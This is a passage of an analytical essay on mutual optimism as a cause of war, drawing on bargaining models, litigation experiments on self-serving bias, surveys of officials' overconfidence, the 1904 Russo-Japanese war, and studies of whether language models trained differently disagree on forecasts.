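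Past wars raise the same difficulty, because the result of a war shows who won but not why. If an army with a new gun and a brilliant general wins, one country's planners may credit the gun and another's the general. Loh and Phelan (2016) find in *Rational Polarization* that when evidence has fewer dimensions than whatever produced it, two people with different priors who see the same evidence may disagree for ever, and more strongly as the evidence accumulates. In Smith and Stam's model, battles bring the two sides' expectations together because both sides agree on what a victory shows. Governments would need the same agreement about any trial they accepted in place of a war.

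### Simplifying the same data

The people in these examples can keep every hypothesis in mind and update perfectly. Haghtalab, Jackson and Procaccia (2021), in *Belief polarization in a complex world*, study learners who can handle only limited complexity. Each learner looks for a rule that predicts outcomes from circumstances, and accepts some errors to keep the rule simple. If ten factors matter about equally but a person can track only seven, people who have seen slightly different samples may choose different sets of seven. Haghtalab and colleagues show that such people can go on disagreeing substantially however much data they see, even though all of it comes from the same source and a rule with all ten factors would make no errors.

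In the American Housing Survey, for example, a standard statistical method for selecting variables picks very different ones depending on which random sample of the data it is run on.

Applied to war, the idea implies that two sides with the same archive can each be confident of winning. Suppose ten factors matter and each side's staff can track only seven. The two staffs must then have at least four factors in common. Suppose they have exactly four, two favouring A and two favouring B, and that each staff's other three factors all favour its own side. Each staff then counts five factors for its own side and two for the other. A staff that could track all ten would count five for each side.

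However, nothing in the model makes a staff choose the factors that favour its own country. If the three factors that only A's staff tracked had favoured B, and those that only B's staff tracked had favoured A, both sides would have expected to lose and could have settled easily. The model explains why people with the same data disagree, but both sides will be optimistic only if bias or chance leads each staff to track factors that favour its own country.

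These learners fit Fearon's description of bounded rationality. More capacity could bring them closer to agreement, but Haghtalab and colleagues find that a carefully chosen change in the data can also make learners select similar rules and so nearly agree. A mediator might do something similar by directing both staffs to the same factors.

Haghtalab and colleagues also consider two people who exchange most of their past observations but keep slightly more of their own. Suppose that after such an exchange, attacks with the new gun succeed in 51 per cent of the cases in A's files and 49 per cent of those in B's. If each staff must predict either success or failure, A's staff predicts success and B's predicts failure. If they can give probabilities instead, their answers are 0.51 and 0.49, and the disagreement almost vanishes. This kind of disagreement therefore matters for war mainly if leaders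 ask their staffs for a yes or a no.

### Does lasting disagreement prevent a deal?

If evidence does not end a disagreement, two sides may have to bargain in spite of it, and in one kind of bargaining they can. *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) studies two sides dividing a prize that loses value with every delay. On each date, chance picks one side to make an offer, and the other side accepts it or waits. Making the offer is an advantage because the other side loses something by refusing. Each side may overestimate its own chance of being picked. Yildiz measures their optimism by how much the two estimates sum to more than one, as in the inequality for war.

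Suppose each side is certain that it will make all the remaining offers. The prize is worth 1 today, 0.6 tomorrow and nothing after that. Tomorrow, whoever makes the offer can take everything, because a refusal would leave the other side with nothing. Each side expects to make that offer, so neither will accept less than 0.6 today. Together they demand 1.2, which is more than the prize is worth, so they wait. Yildiz notes that Landes's and Posner's models of litigation have this two-stage structure, with a trial as the second stage.

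The result changes if there are four dates instead of two. The prize again loses 40 per cent of its value from each date to the next, and is worthless after the last. The table gives each side's expectations as a share of the prize's value on each date.

| Date | What each side expects from waiting | Total demanded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the last) | 0 | 0 | Deal; the side making the offer takes everything |
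| 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | No deal |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.72 | Deal; the side making the offer keeps 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.77 | Deal |

At date 1, both sides know that they would fail to agree at date 2. Refusing an offer at date 1 therefore means waiting until date 3, when the prize will have lost nearly two-thirds of its value, so either side would accept 0.36 and leave 0.64 to the side making the offer. At date 0, each side is certain that it will make the offer at date 1, but 0.64 at date 1 is worth only 0.38 at date 0. The shares they expect from waiting add up to less than the whole prize, so they settle at once, even though neither has become less optimistic.

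Yildiz proves that this holds generally. If both sides know that they will remain optimistic for long enough, and they do not expect to learn from one another's luck in making offers, they agree immediately. A can get a large share tomorrow only if B consents, and a confident B will consent only to terms that match its own hopes. If A knows that B will still be confident tomorrow, A has little to gain by waiting. The theorem covers two parties, and Yildiz later reported S. Nageeb Ali's finding that lasting optimism can cause delay among three or more. In *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, Ortner (2012) finds that optimism can also cause wasteful delay between two parties when the size of the prize fluctuates, but that the waste disappears if they can make offers often enough.

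Optimism about victory is different, because a state that expects to win a war doesn't need its opponent's consent to collect its winnings. Yildiz calls what a party can get by walking away an outside option, and he acknowledges that optimism about outside options can prevent agreement no matter how long the other side stays optimistic. Suppose A and B are each certain that they could walk away tomorrow with 0.6 of the prize, which loses 10 per cent of its value overnight. Each demands 0.54 today, so together they demand 1.08, which is more than the whole prize. Knowing that B will remain confident doesn't lower A's demand, because A expects to get its share without B's consent. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect peace between two governments that each expect to gain by fighting.

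Some of the optimism in a conflict does concern bargaining, though. Two governments may each expect a mediator to take its side in the next round of talks, or a great power to pressure its opponent. Each can benefit from such help only through an agreement that its opponent also signs, so Yildiz's reasoning applies. If it is clear that both will keep believing the mediator favours them, they have little reason to wait for the next round.

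### Waiting for events to persuade the other side

In *Waiting to Persuade*, Yildiz lets the two sides learn as they bargain, and the delay in reaching agreement returns. If A believes it has a strong bargaining position, it expects events to show this. B will see the same events, so A expects B to change its mind and accept A's terms. A may therefore prefer to wait, and so may B, because it expects events to persuade A.

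In the model, each side starts as if it had already seen a certain number of offers. Suppose A reasons as if it had made 8 of the last 10, and B as if A had made only 2 of them. Each side then thinks that it has a 0.8 chance of making any future offer. Both add each new offer to their imagined record. After t dates on which A has made m offers, the two sides' estimates of A's chance of making the next one are

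**A: (8 + m) / (10 + t), and B: (2 + m) / (10 + t)**

The difference between them is always 6 / (10 + t), whoever has made the offers so far, so both sides can work out in advance how quickly their disagreement will shrink. Yildiz proves that they also know from the start when they will settle. They don't know the terms, because these depend on who makes the offers in the meantime.

If each date of delay reduces the value of the prize by 1 per cent, Yildiz's formulas put the settlement between date 10 and date 13. The two sides are still far from agreeing then, and their estimates add up to between 1.26 and 1.30. Their optimism would not become too small to cause delay until about date 584. They settle much earlier because their learning has slowed. By then, one more offer will hardly change B's mind, so A no longer expects to gain by waiting.

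Now suppose A reasons as if it had made 80 of the last 100 offers, and B as if A had made 20 of them. Their estimates are the same as before, but new events change those estimates much less, so the disagreement will last far longer. A and B settle immediately because neither expects to persuade the other soon.

Patience makes the delay longer. Yildiz shows that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the sides are patient enough, whatever their initial level of optimism and however firmly they hold their beliefs. For sides this patient, the total loss from waiting becomes very small.

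The prospect of shared evidence can therefore keep two sides from settling, even though the evidence brings their beliefs closer. In Yildiz's model, the evidence comes from outside, and the two sides lose only time by waiting for it. In a war, they have to fight to get it, as in Smith and Stam's model. A government that expects the next battle to change its opponent's mind has a reason to fight that battle. A promised inspection or a coming election could also give both sides a reason to postpone a deal, if each expects the result to support its own view.

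Yildiz assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs. If they didn't, he expects both sides would pretend to be more confident and harder to persuade than they were, because a side with that reputation gets better terms. This pretending would probably lengthen the delay.

### Fighting on after the odds are known

In *Optimism and commitment*, Ponsati and Sanchez-Pages (2010) describe a war that continues after the disagreement about strength has ended. They keep the common prior and attribute optimism to private information. Like Fey and Ramsay, they object to Smith and Stam's approach because they consider openly known differences in priors inconsistent with full rationality. Yildiz had already argued, citing Savage, that the two are consistent.

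In their model, two sides alternate between talks and confrontation. During talks, one side makes an offer, and if the other refuses, a confrontation may give one of them control of something valuable, such as an oilfield. The side in control then claims a large, fixed share of the prize and cannot lower the claim. Its opponent can either surrender or fight on until the claimant loses control and talks resume.

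A side has some idea of how well it could hold what it captured, but its opponent does not. The side making the offer may therefore risk making a low one, as in Slantchev and Tarar's example. In one of Ponsati and Sanchez-Pages's examples, the opponent is weak with probability 0.83, and a low offer is worth the risk if that probability is above 0.79. The low offer is therefore made, and there is a 0.17 probability that the opponent is strong and refuses it.

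Once a side has captured the oilfield, both sides learn exactly how likely it is to keep control from one round to the next. Suppose the side in control demands 0.8 of the prize, each round of fighting reduces the value of a later settlement by a fifth, and renewed talks would give each side 0.5 on average. If the probability of keeping control is 0.9 each round, the opponent can expect only about 0.14 from fighting on, so it surrenders in return for 0.2. If that probability is 0.5, the opponent fights on because it can expect about 0.33.

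The claimant also expects only about 0.33 in that case. The two sides no longer disagree, and both would prefer to divide the prize equally at once. They keep fighting because the claimant cannot withdraw its claim. Ponsati and Sanchez-Pages attribute such rigidity to domestic politics, in which radical groups press for extreme claims and advisers bring leaders only good news. They cite Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 as wars that turned against the side that made the claim. Both cases fit the pattern, but they do not show whether the leaders were unable to back down or merely unwilling.

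Two sides with different priors could end up in the same position. A government that starts out too confident that its opponent is weak will make the same low offer as one that only lacks information. The first battles may correct its estimate, but by then its opponent may hold the oilfield and have made a claim that it cannot abandon.

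## Do people with the same facts expect different outcomes and fight over them?

An overconfident government behaves much like one that lacks information, so a historian may struggle to tell them apart. Suppose the historian finds memoranda in which A's staff puts A's chance of victory at 0.8 and B's staff puts B's at 0.7. Each staff may have known something the other did not. They may instead have known the same facts but started from different priors or used different models. Or each may have read the same facts in whatever way favoured its own side, which psychologists call a self-serving bias.

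To separate them, a historian needs evidence about more than the estimates themselves.

| Source of the disagreement | If each side reads all the other's files | If neutral experts read all the files | When the disagreement begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | The estimates come together | The experts largely agree | When one side learns something the other does not |
| Different priors or models | The estimates can stay apart | The experts disagree among themselves | Before the dispute, for example in training manuals |
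| Self-serving bias | The estimates stay apart | The experts' average falls between the two sides | When each side acquires a stake in the answer |

Rival governments rarely show each other all their files, so historical cases seldom provide the evidence in the second column. Even if they did, a government might keep its estimate only because it suspected the files were forged.

Studying only wars can also give a misleading picture of how governments judge their chances. Suppose that A and B are always evenly matched, and that each staff independently puts its own side's chance of winning at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, with equal probability. If war costs each side 0.2 of the prize, some fixed division will satisfy both sides unless both staffs say 0.75, which happens in one crisis out of nine. The staffs are right on average, but a historian who studied only the wars would find two overconfident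 governments every time and might conclude that governments generally overestimate their chances. To tell scattered priors from a general bias, the historian would also have to study the eight out of nine crises that ended peacefully.

### Bargainers who read the same file

Experimenters can give both sides the same information and make sure each knows the other has it too. In a 1954 study by Hastorf and Cantril, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a bad-tempered football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students from each university counted more fouls by the other team than that team's own students did. The students were not randomly assigned to a university, so they may have known or believed different things about the teams beforehand.

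Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer avoided this problem in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by assigning people to sides at random. Autor describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). One participant plays a motorcyclist who is suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident, and another plays the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and know that their pages are identical. A judge in Texas has read the same material and decided on an award, which the participants don't know. Each participant predicts the award and earns a small bonus for coming within $5,000.

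The two then have 30 minutes to settle. They submit bids every five minutes, and each loses $5,000 in legal fees whenever the bids fail to overlap. If they never settle, the motorcyclist receives the judge's award of $30,560 and each side pays $25,000 in fees. (The participants played for real money at a rate of $1 for every $10,000.)

In these experiments, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did. Private information about the case cannot explain this gap, because neither side had any. Different priors can't explain it either. Some participants no doubt trusted motorcyclists more than others did, but roles were assigned at random, so these people were equally likely to be plaintiffs or defendants.

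The 1995 experiment also varied when people learned their roles. One group learned them before reading the file. The other learned them just before negotiating, after reading the file and predicting the award. Bargainers who knew their roles from the start settled less often. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

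Different priors would have made failures just as common in the second group, which contained the same mix of people. The extra failures therefore came from reading the file as a plaintiff or as a defendant. The researchers had expected this because they hypothesized that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Autor adds that the timing of the roles no longer seemed to affect settlement once the researchers accounted for how differently the two sides saw the case.

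A general staff, like the first group, always knows which side it serves before it reads any report, so its interpretation may already favour that side when the two governments start to bargain.

### What remains when the bias is gone

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case to test whether they could remove the bias. Ninety-eight business students bargained in pairs for points towards their grades. Some pairs negotiated as before. In the others, each student first read a warning that litigants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, then listed the weaknesses in their side's case.

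| | Pairs that negotiated as before | Pairs that listed their weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Average amount by which the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Share of pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Writing the list gave the students no new facts. A student who had started from an unusual prior but had already weighed every page properly would have had no reason to change her prediction. The fall in the average gap suggests that most of the gap arose because students had neglected evidence they already had. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that the students may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. But the warning alone is unlikely to explain the result. In earlier research, telling people about the bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they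 settled, because they expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

The average gap almost disappeared, but individual pairs still disagreed. The published standard errors imply that the gap between plaintiff and defendant had a standard deviation of about $29,000 among the pairs that listed their weaknesses and about $20,000 among the others. People who had read the same 27 pages and showed no clear bias towards their own side could therefore still differ by tens of thousands of dollars over a $100,000 claim. This is the part of the disagreement that most resembles a difference in priors or models, though careless guessing would also produce some of it.

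Despite this remaining disagreement, all but one of the 23 pairs settled, and Babcock and colleagues found no relationship between how far a pair's predictions differed and how long the pair took to settle. One reason is that the plaintiff was about as likely to expect less than the defendant as to expect more, and a plaintiff who expects less is easy to satisfy. Twenty-three pairs are too few to show that such disagreement never matters, but in this experiment the disagreement that led to costly failures to settle was mostly self-serving.

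The pairs that failed to settle also test the inequality for lawsuits. Their predictions differed by $41,800 on average, compared with $6,562 for the pairs that settled. Failing to settle cost a pair $50,000 in fees, so even a gap of $41,800 left room for a deal at the start. But each failed round reduced the fees a settlement could save by $10,000. After one failed round, a pair with that gap could save only $40,000 by settling, which was less than the gap. If two sides hold out for better terms, the savings from settling may thus fall below their disagreement and rule out a deal, even if neither side becomes more confident.

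### Do experienced bargainers do better?

Students who have just learned which side they are on may not behave like professional negotiators. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997) also reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked negotiators on each side which school districts were comparable to their own, since both sides used such comparisons to argue about pay. They found a self-serving bias in the answers, and this bias was associated with failed negotiations.

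The two staffs that consulted different past wars, one looking at guns and the other at trenches, disagreed in the same way. The teachers' negotiations suggest that such a choice may be self-serving rather than an honest difference in models, because each side may favour comparisons that strengthen its case. But the field study of these negotiations is weaker evidence than the experiments. Autor points out that negotiators may have named favourable districts as a tactic, without believing in the comparison, and that some other factor could explain both the choices and the strikes.

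In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people bargain in a laboratory while a costly strike continued until they agreed. The more each side's idea of a fair outcome favoured itself, the longer the strikes lasted. People in these experiments may therefore have refused offers because of what they thought they deserved as well as what they expected to get. Similarly, a government might agree with its opponent about each side's odds of winning and still reject terms it considers unjust, which would be a different cause of war from a disagreement about who would win.

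### How well do security officials judge the odds?

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested people much closer to decisions about war. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were taking courses at four institutions, including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most of the statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members together spend more on defence than the rest of the world. Some concerned the future, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

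Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They could usually tell which statements were more likely to be true, but they put far too much weight on that knowledge. Friedman scored each person by the average squared distance between their estimates and the truth, so lower scores are better. The average official scored 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent to everything.

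Overconfidence of this kind can create a dangerous disagreement when each staff leans towards its own side. If each gives its own side a 0.9 chance of winning, the estimates add up to 1.8, and no fixed division satisfies both when war costs each side 0.2. Friedman advises officials who think something likely to consider a figure nearer 60 per cent than 90. If both staffs did so, their estimates would add up to about 1.2 and they could settle. The danger does not arise if both staffs think A will probably win and both exaggerate, because A may then put its chance at 0.9 and B may put its own at 0.1, which still add up to one.

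Friedman also found that people are biased towards whichever statement they are considering. He asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 questions of this kind, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 per cent. Each official saw a randomly chosen version, so private information or different priors cannot explain the extra 10 points.

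Friedman suggests that this bias may contribute to mutual optimism. One staff may ask whether its attack will succeed while the other asks whether its defence will hold, and each may then overestimate the chance of the outcome it asked about. An excess of 10 points would rule out a deal only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting were worth less than a tenth of the prize. The excess could be larger when officials judge their own army's prospects, but Friedman's officials were not comparing themselves with a rival. His 110 per cent measures how wording affects answers, not how far two hostile governments would disagree.

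Some of the overconfidence is easy to reduce. Before the survey, Friedman had a random group of officials spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, mostly because they gave less extreme answers. Yet warnings had failed with the litigants in the earlier experiments. This may be because litigants who learn about bias can suspect their opponent of it, whereas Friedman's officials had only their own answers to correct. If so, a briefing on overconfidence might improve a staff's judgments of facts about the world more than its estimate of who would win a war.

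Surveys also capture quick judgments, whereas governments usually have longer to consider a war. Friedman reports that David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident, while smaller studies of American intelligence judgments gave mixed results. Careful analysis may therefore remove much of the overconfidence that his survey found. He replies that first impressions influence later analysis, and that leaders sometimes do little analysis. He cites the American invasion of Iraq, which senior officials approved on the intuitive assumption that the army could easily stabilise the country once Saddam Hussein's government fell.

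The experiments show that people often expect different outcomes from the same facts, and that some of them then pay to fight over it. They are much weaker evidence of how many wars begin this way, because the bargainers could not attack each other or hide anything about the case, and the officials had no opponent. In a real crisis, private information, different priors and bias may all be present, as they were in the war between Russia and Japan.

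### Russia and Japan in 1904

Russian leaders had been almost certain of winning the war, while Japan's chief of staff had given his own side even odds. Japan won, but this does not show that the Russians had misjudged the odds, because a side with a 90 per cent chance of victory loses one time in ten. A historian has to examine how each government reached its estimate.

Fearon attributes much of the gap to private information that Japan held. Japan's leaders knew how a decade of reform, training and investment had changed their army, and their intelligence service had given them a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia.

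The quality of Japan's army was private information in the usual sense, and Russia's ignorance of it could account for Russian confidence. Japan's plans for exploiting the weaknesses of Russian forces in Northeast Asia were also secret. But the weaknesses themselves were facts about Russia's own army, and if Japanese spies could discover them, the Russian government could have done so too. Its failure to take account of them looks more like negligence or bias than a lack of access to Japanese secrets.

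Most European observers expected the same result as Russia. They had no army in the war, so their agreement counts against the idea that Russian leaders were confident only because they were judging their own side. It is consistent with both of the other explanations. The observers lacked the same information about Japan that Russia lacked, which supports Fearon's explanation. They may also have shared Russia's assumptions about how an Asian army would perform against a European one, in which case they started from a similar prior.

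British estimates could provide a better test. Britain had recently become Japan's ally, and Fearon notes that the British knew more than other Europeans about Japan's capabilities and organisation. If British officers who had seen the Japanese army rated its chances much higher than French or German officers did, private information would probably explain most of the gap. If those British officers still expected Russia to win easily, a shared prior would be more plausible. Fearon gives no British estimate of the odds. Even a high estimate might not reflect better information, because an ally has other reasons to think well of its partner.

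Self-serving bias fits Japan's leaders poorly, since their estimate was so modest. As they decided on war, the navy asked for a two-week delay to even the odds at sea. The bias may fit Russia better. Ian Nish, a historian whom Fearon cites, writes that many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt compared with their own. This could be a prior or a flattering way to read the evidence. Nish also suggests that Russians thought little of the Japanese army because it had deliberately concealed its strength, so what looks like an old prejudice may have come from missing information.

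Disclosure would have helped to settle the matter, but Japan never tried it. According to Fearon, Russia would not have believed Japan's claims, and revealing the plan of attack could have ruined it. Historians therefore cannot learn what the Russians would have thought had they known the truth. The Russian staff might have lowered its estimate to match Japan's, or it might equally have remained sure that the Japanese reforms would not matter in battle.

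Russian leaders also misjudged what Japan would do. According to Fearon, the Tsar and his advisers saw a war in Asia as a costly distraction and did not want one. They made no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria in the proposals the two governments exchanged in 1903, because they believed that Japan would not dare to attack and would have to settle for less. They apparently assumed that Japan also saw itself as weak. The two staffs in the gun example, by contrast, know each other's estimates and can foresee that they will not agree on terms. If the Russian government had known that Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even, it might have offered more over Korea while remaining just as sure that it would win.

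## Do differently trained AI systems expect different things from the same facts?

A researcher can give the same file to two language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask each repeatedly who would win a war. If their answers differ consistently, the cause cannot be a report that only one of them received. Historians cannot run a similar test on the Russian staff of 1904, because they cannot show it Japan's files and see whether its estimate changes.

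### What plays the part of a prior?

A language model is a very large formula that takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a probability for every word that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine these probabilities. The weights start out random. The developer adjusts them step by step to make the model better at predicting a huge collection of text, then tunes them further, for example by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. In most uses the weights then stay fixed.

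What a model infers from a prompt therefore depends on its training text, architecture, random starting weights and later tuning. Together these correspond to a general staff's prior and world model, and the prompt, including any documents or search results in it, corresponds to the staff's information. If A's system has a spy's report in its prompt and B's does not, A has private information, and A can remove the difference by giving B the report. If the two systems still answer identical prompts differently, the cause is in their weights, apart from random variation that averages out over many repetitions.

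A researcher can also test whether two systems differ in their starting probabilities or in their models of war. Suppose that both systems put A's chance of winning at 0.3 before they see any news. After the same report, one puts it at 0.7 and the other at 0.4. The first system's odds rose by a factor of about 5.4 and the second's by about 1.6, so the systems disagree about how strongly the report favors A.

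Training text is information too, so the line between priors and information is no sharper for AI systems than it was for generals. But a government can copy its training files for another government, which it cannot do with its generals' thirty years of experience. It may not want to share them. If A tunes its system on classified records, the weights will contain A's private information, and giving both systems the same prompt will not share it. Even two systems trained on the same files could expect different things because their designs or random starting weights differ.

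Calling a model's outputs a prior also assumes that its probabilities are consistent with one another, which they often are not. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested this by putting 14 related questions about a stock's price to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. If the answers break the rules of probability, a trader can place a set of bets against them that wins whatever the stock does. In 48 of the 100 cases, the guaranteed profit was at least 0.1 per cent of the money staked, but it reached 1 per cent in only six. Inconsistencies this small would not matter much in a dispute over who would win a war, but the model's answers about wars may be less consistent than its answers about stocks.

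### Do models make the same mistakes?

Two good models will agree on many exam questions because both answer them correctly, so researchers judge how alike models are by comparing their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in the first set and 60 per cent in the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced about 13 and 33 per cent. Errors were more alike between models from the same company or with the same basic architecture. They were also more alike between more accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture.

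Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for accuracy:

**similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Two unrelated models that each get 90 per cent of questions right will both be right on 81 per cent and both be wrong on 1 per cent, so their chance agreement is 0.82. If they are actually right or wrong together on 91 per cent of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by using the probability that each model gives to every answer, so two models that give an answer probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 count as almost the same. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. They found that more capable models made more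 similar mistakes.

Later tuning may be part of the reason. Goel and colleagues found that the trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a similar effect among AI agents that bet against one another, and attributes it to tuning on people's preferences. In markets of ten agents, all ten were right together or wrong together far more often than independent forecasters would be. Most of these experiments used a single small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so some of the similarity is unsurprising.

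Separately trained models may also make the same mistakes because they come to encode the world in similar ways. A model turns each input into a long list of numbers called a representation. Goel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues which found that these representations converge as models become more capable, even between image models and text models. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study which showed that researchers can translate one model's representations into another's. But models with similar representations might still make different forecasts, just as the two staffs agreed about the gun but disagreed about the war.

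Models can also agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On one, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

Goel and colleagues worry that AI models will share blind spots as people come to rely on models to check other models' work. But for two governments on the verge of war, making the same mistake about the odds of winning is less dangerous than disagreeing about them, because the two sides can still settle.

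### How far apart are their forecasts?

Exam questions have known answers, many of which appear in the training text. Questions about the future are closer to what a government would ask. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 such questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3.

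Some of that correlation may come from the events rather than the models. If a forecaster's error is the difference between her probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then all forecasters' errors depend on the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen, and two models give unrelated probabilities scattered around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both models' probabilities will be about 0.5 too low when an event happens and about 0.5 too high when it does not, so their errors will have a correlation of 0.96. The comparison with people is therefore informative only if the earlier research measured errors in the same way.

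Correlating the forecasts themselves avoids this problem. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked seven models for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win in 104 football matches, and the average correlation between two models' forecasts was 0.943. But even a perfect correlation would not rule out a dangerous disagreement. Suppose one system put A's chance of winning 0.3 higher than another system did in every possible war. Their forecasts would correlate perfectly, but if A relied on the first system and B on the second, the two sides' estimates of their own chances would add up to 1.3.

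The football forecasts were close in level as well. Averaging the seven models' probabilities improved on the typical model's score by only 0.0047. Because the score measures squared errors, that improvement equals the spread of the forecasts around their average, which implies that two models' probabilities for the same result typically differed by about six percentage points. If forecasts of war differed this little, the disagreement could rule out a deal only when the total cost of fighting was below about 6 per cent of the prize.

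*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models made highly correlated predictions on yes-or-no questions from a benchmark run by the forecasting site Metaculus. The predictions of xAI's Grok 4 were less correlated with the rest. How much two governments disagree might therefore depend on whose AI systems they buy.

A government that relies on an AI system may also face one that relies on people. *TimeSeek* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of a model's error and the size of a prediction market's error on the same question. This measure differs from the ones above, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the result leaves open the possibility that two AI systems would agree with each other more than either would with a human staff.

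### Is war different?

Forecasters can learn from thousands of past football matches. A developer who scores two models on the same large set of outcomes will push both towards the true frequencies, much as the two staffs moved towards each other after watching ten trials of the gun. This pressure is much weaker when the models forecast wars between modern armies, because such wars are rare and differ from one another.

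When examples are scarce, two models can fit them all equally well and still disagree about the next case. If the richer army also had the better guns in every war in the training data, one model may base its forecasts on money and another on guns, perhaps only because their weights started from different random numbers. No test on those wars could tell the models apart, but they will disagree when a poorer army has better guns. Neither model had to leave anything out to keep its rule simple, unlike the learners who could track only seven factors out of ten.

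*Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction* (2026) measured how much small neural networks disagree when they are trained to fill in missing words using different samples from the same collection of text. Making the samples four times larger reduced disagreement by between 73 and 82 per cent, depending on the collection. Training for longer on the same samples increased disagreement every time. The networks trained on news agreed most, but they had learned little, since their errors were only about 1 per cent smaller than those of a method that just counts how common each word is. All the networks were tiny compared with commercial models, so the percentages will not carry over, but the direction of the effect suggests that models should differ more on subjects where they have less text to learn from.

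*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), a study of armed conflicts, partly supports this. It tested Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o on 660 cases in which a conflict might escalate. In one version of the test, the models received no evidence and had to rely on what they had learned in training, which is about as close to a prior as an experiment can get. The table covers the seven countries that the study classes as having too little coverage, with 30 cases each. The forecast counts follow from the study's published accuracy figures.

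| Country | Cases that escalated | Llama's forecasts of escalation | GPT-4o's forecasts of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Central African Republic | 9 | 30 | 12 |
| DR Congo | 7 | 30 | 29 |
| Myanmar | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Somalia | 7 | 30 | 9 |
| South Sudan | 9 | 30 | 24 |
| Yemen | 8 | 30 | 11 |
| Total (of 210) | 53 | 210 | 145 |

Llama forecast escalation in every case, while GPT-4o forecast no escalation in 65 cases, so the models disagreed 31 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about Somalia. For Myanmar, both forecast escalation in all 30 cases and were wrong in 27. But in four countries with heavy coverage, GPT-4o missed every escalation.

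Evidence did not reliably make the models more accurate. For Iran, GPT-4o missed all four escalations without evidence, and Llama caught one. With evidence, each model forecast escalation in 12 of the 30 cases, though not necessarily the same 12, and caught two or three of the four escalations. For Ukraine, Llama caught all three escalations without evidence by forecasting escalation every time. With evidence, both models missed all three.

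The models in this study answered yes or no, so a small difference in probability can look like complete disagreement. Both models date from 2024. The study also asked whether fighting would intensify, not who would win.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, used newer models and a war that began after the models' training ended. They chose 11 points in time between 27 February and 6 March, the first days of the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. At each point they gave every model the news available by then and asked questions about what would follow, including 42 whose answers could be checked against later events. The models at first tended to expect rapid containment, but as more news arrived they increasingly converged on accounts of a longer war of attrition. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politically ambiguous matters, such as signals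 between governments and the stability of their leadership.

This is evidence for convergence even on a new war, since the models' accounts changed in the same direction when they received the same news. But Li and colleagues set out to study the models' reasoning, and two models can give the same account of a long war while assigning quite different probabilities to each side winning. The shift also shows again that models can agree and be wrong, because they had shared an expectation that they then had to abandon.

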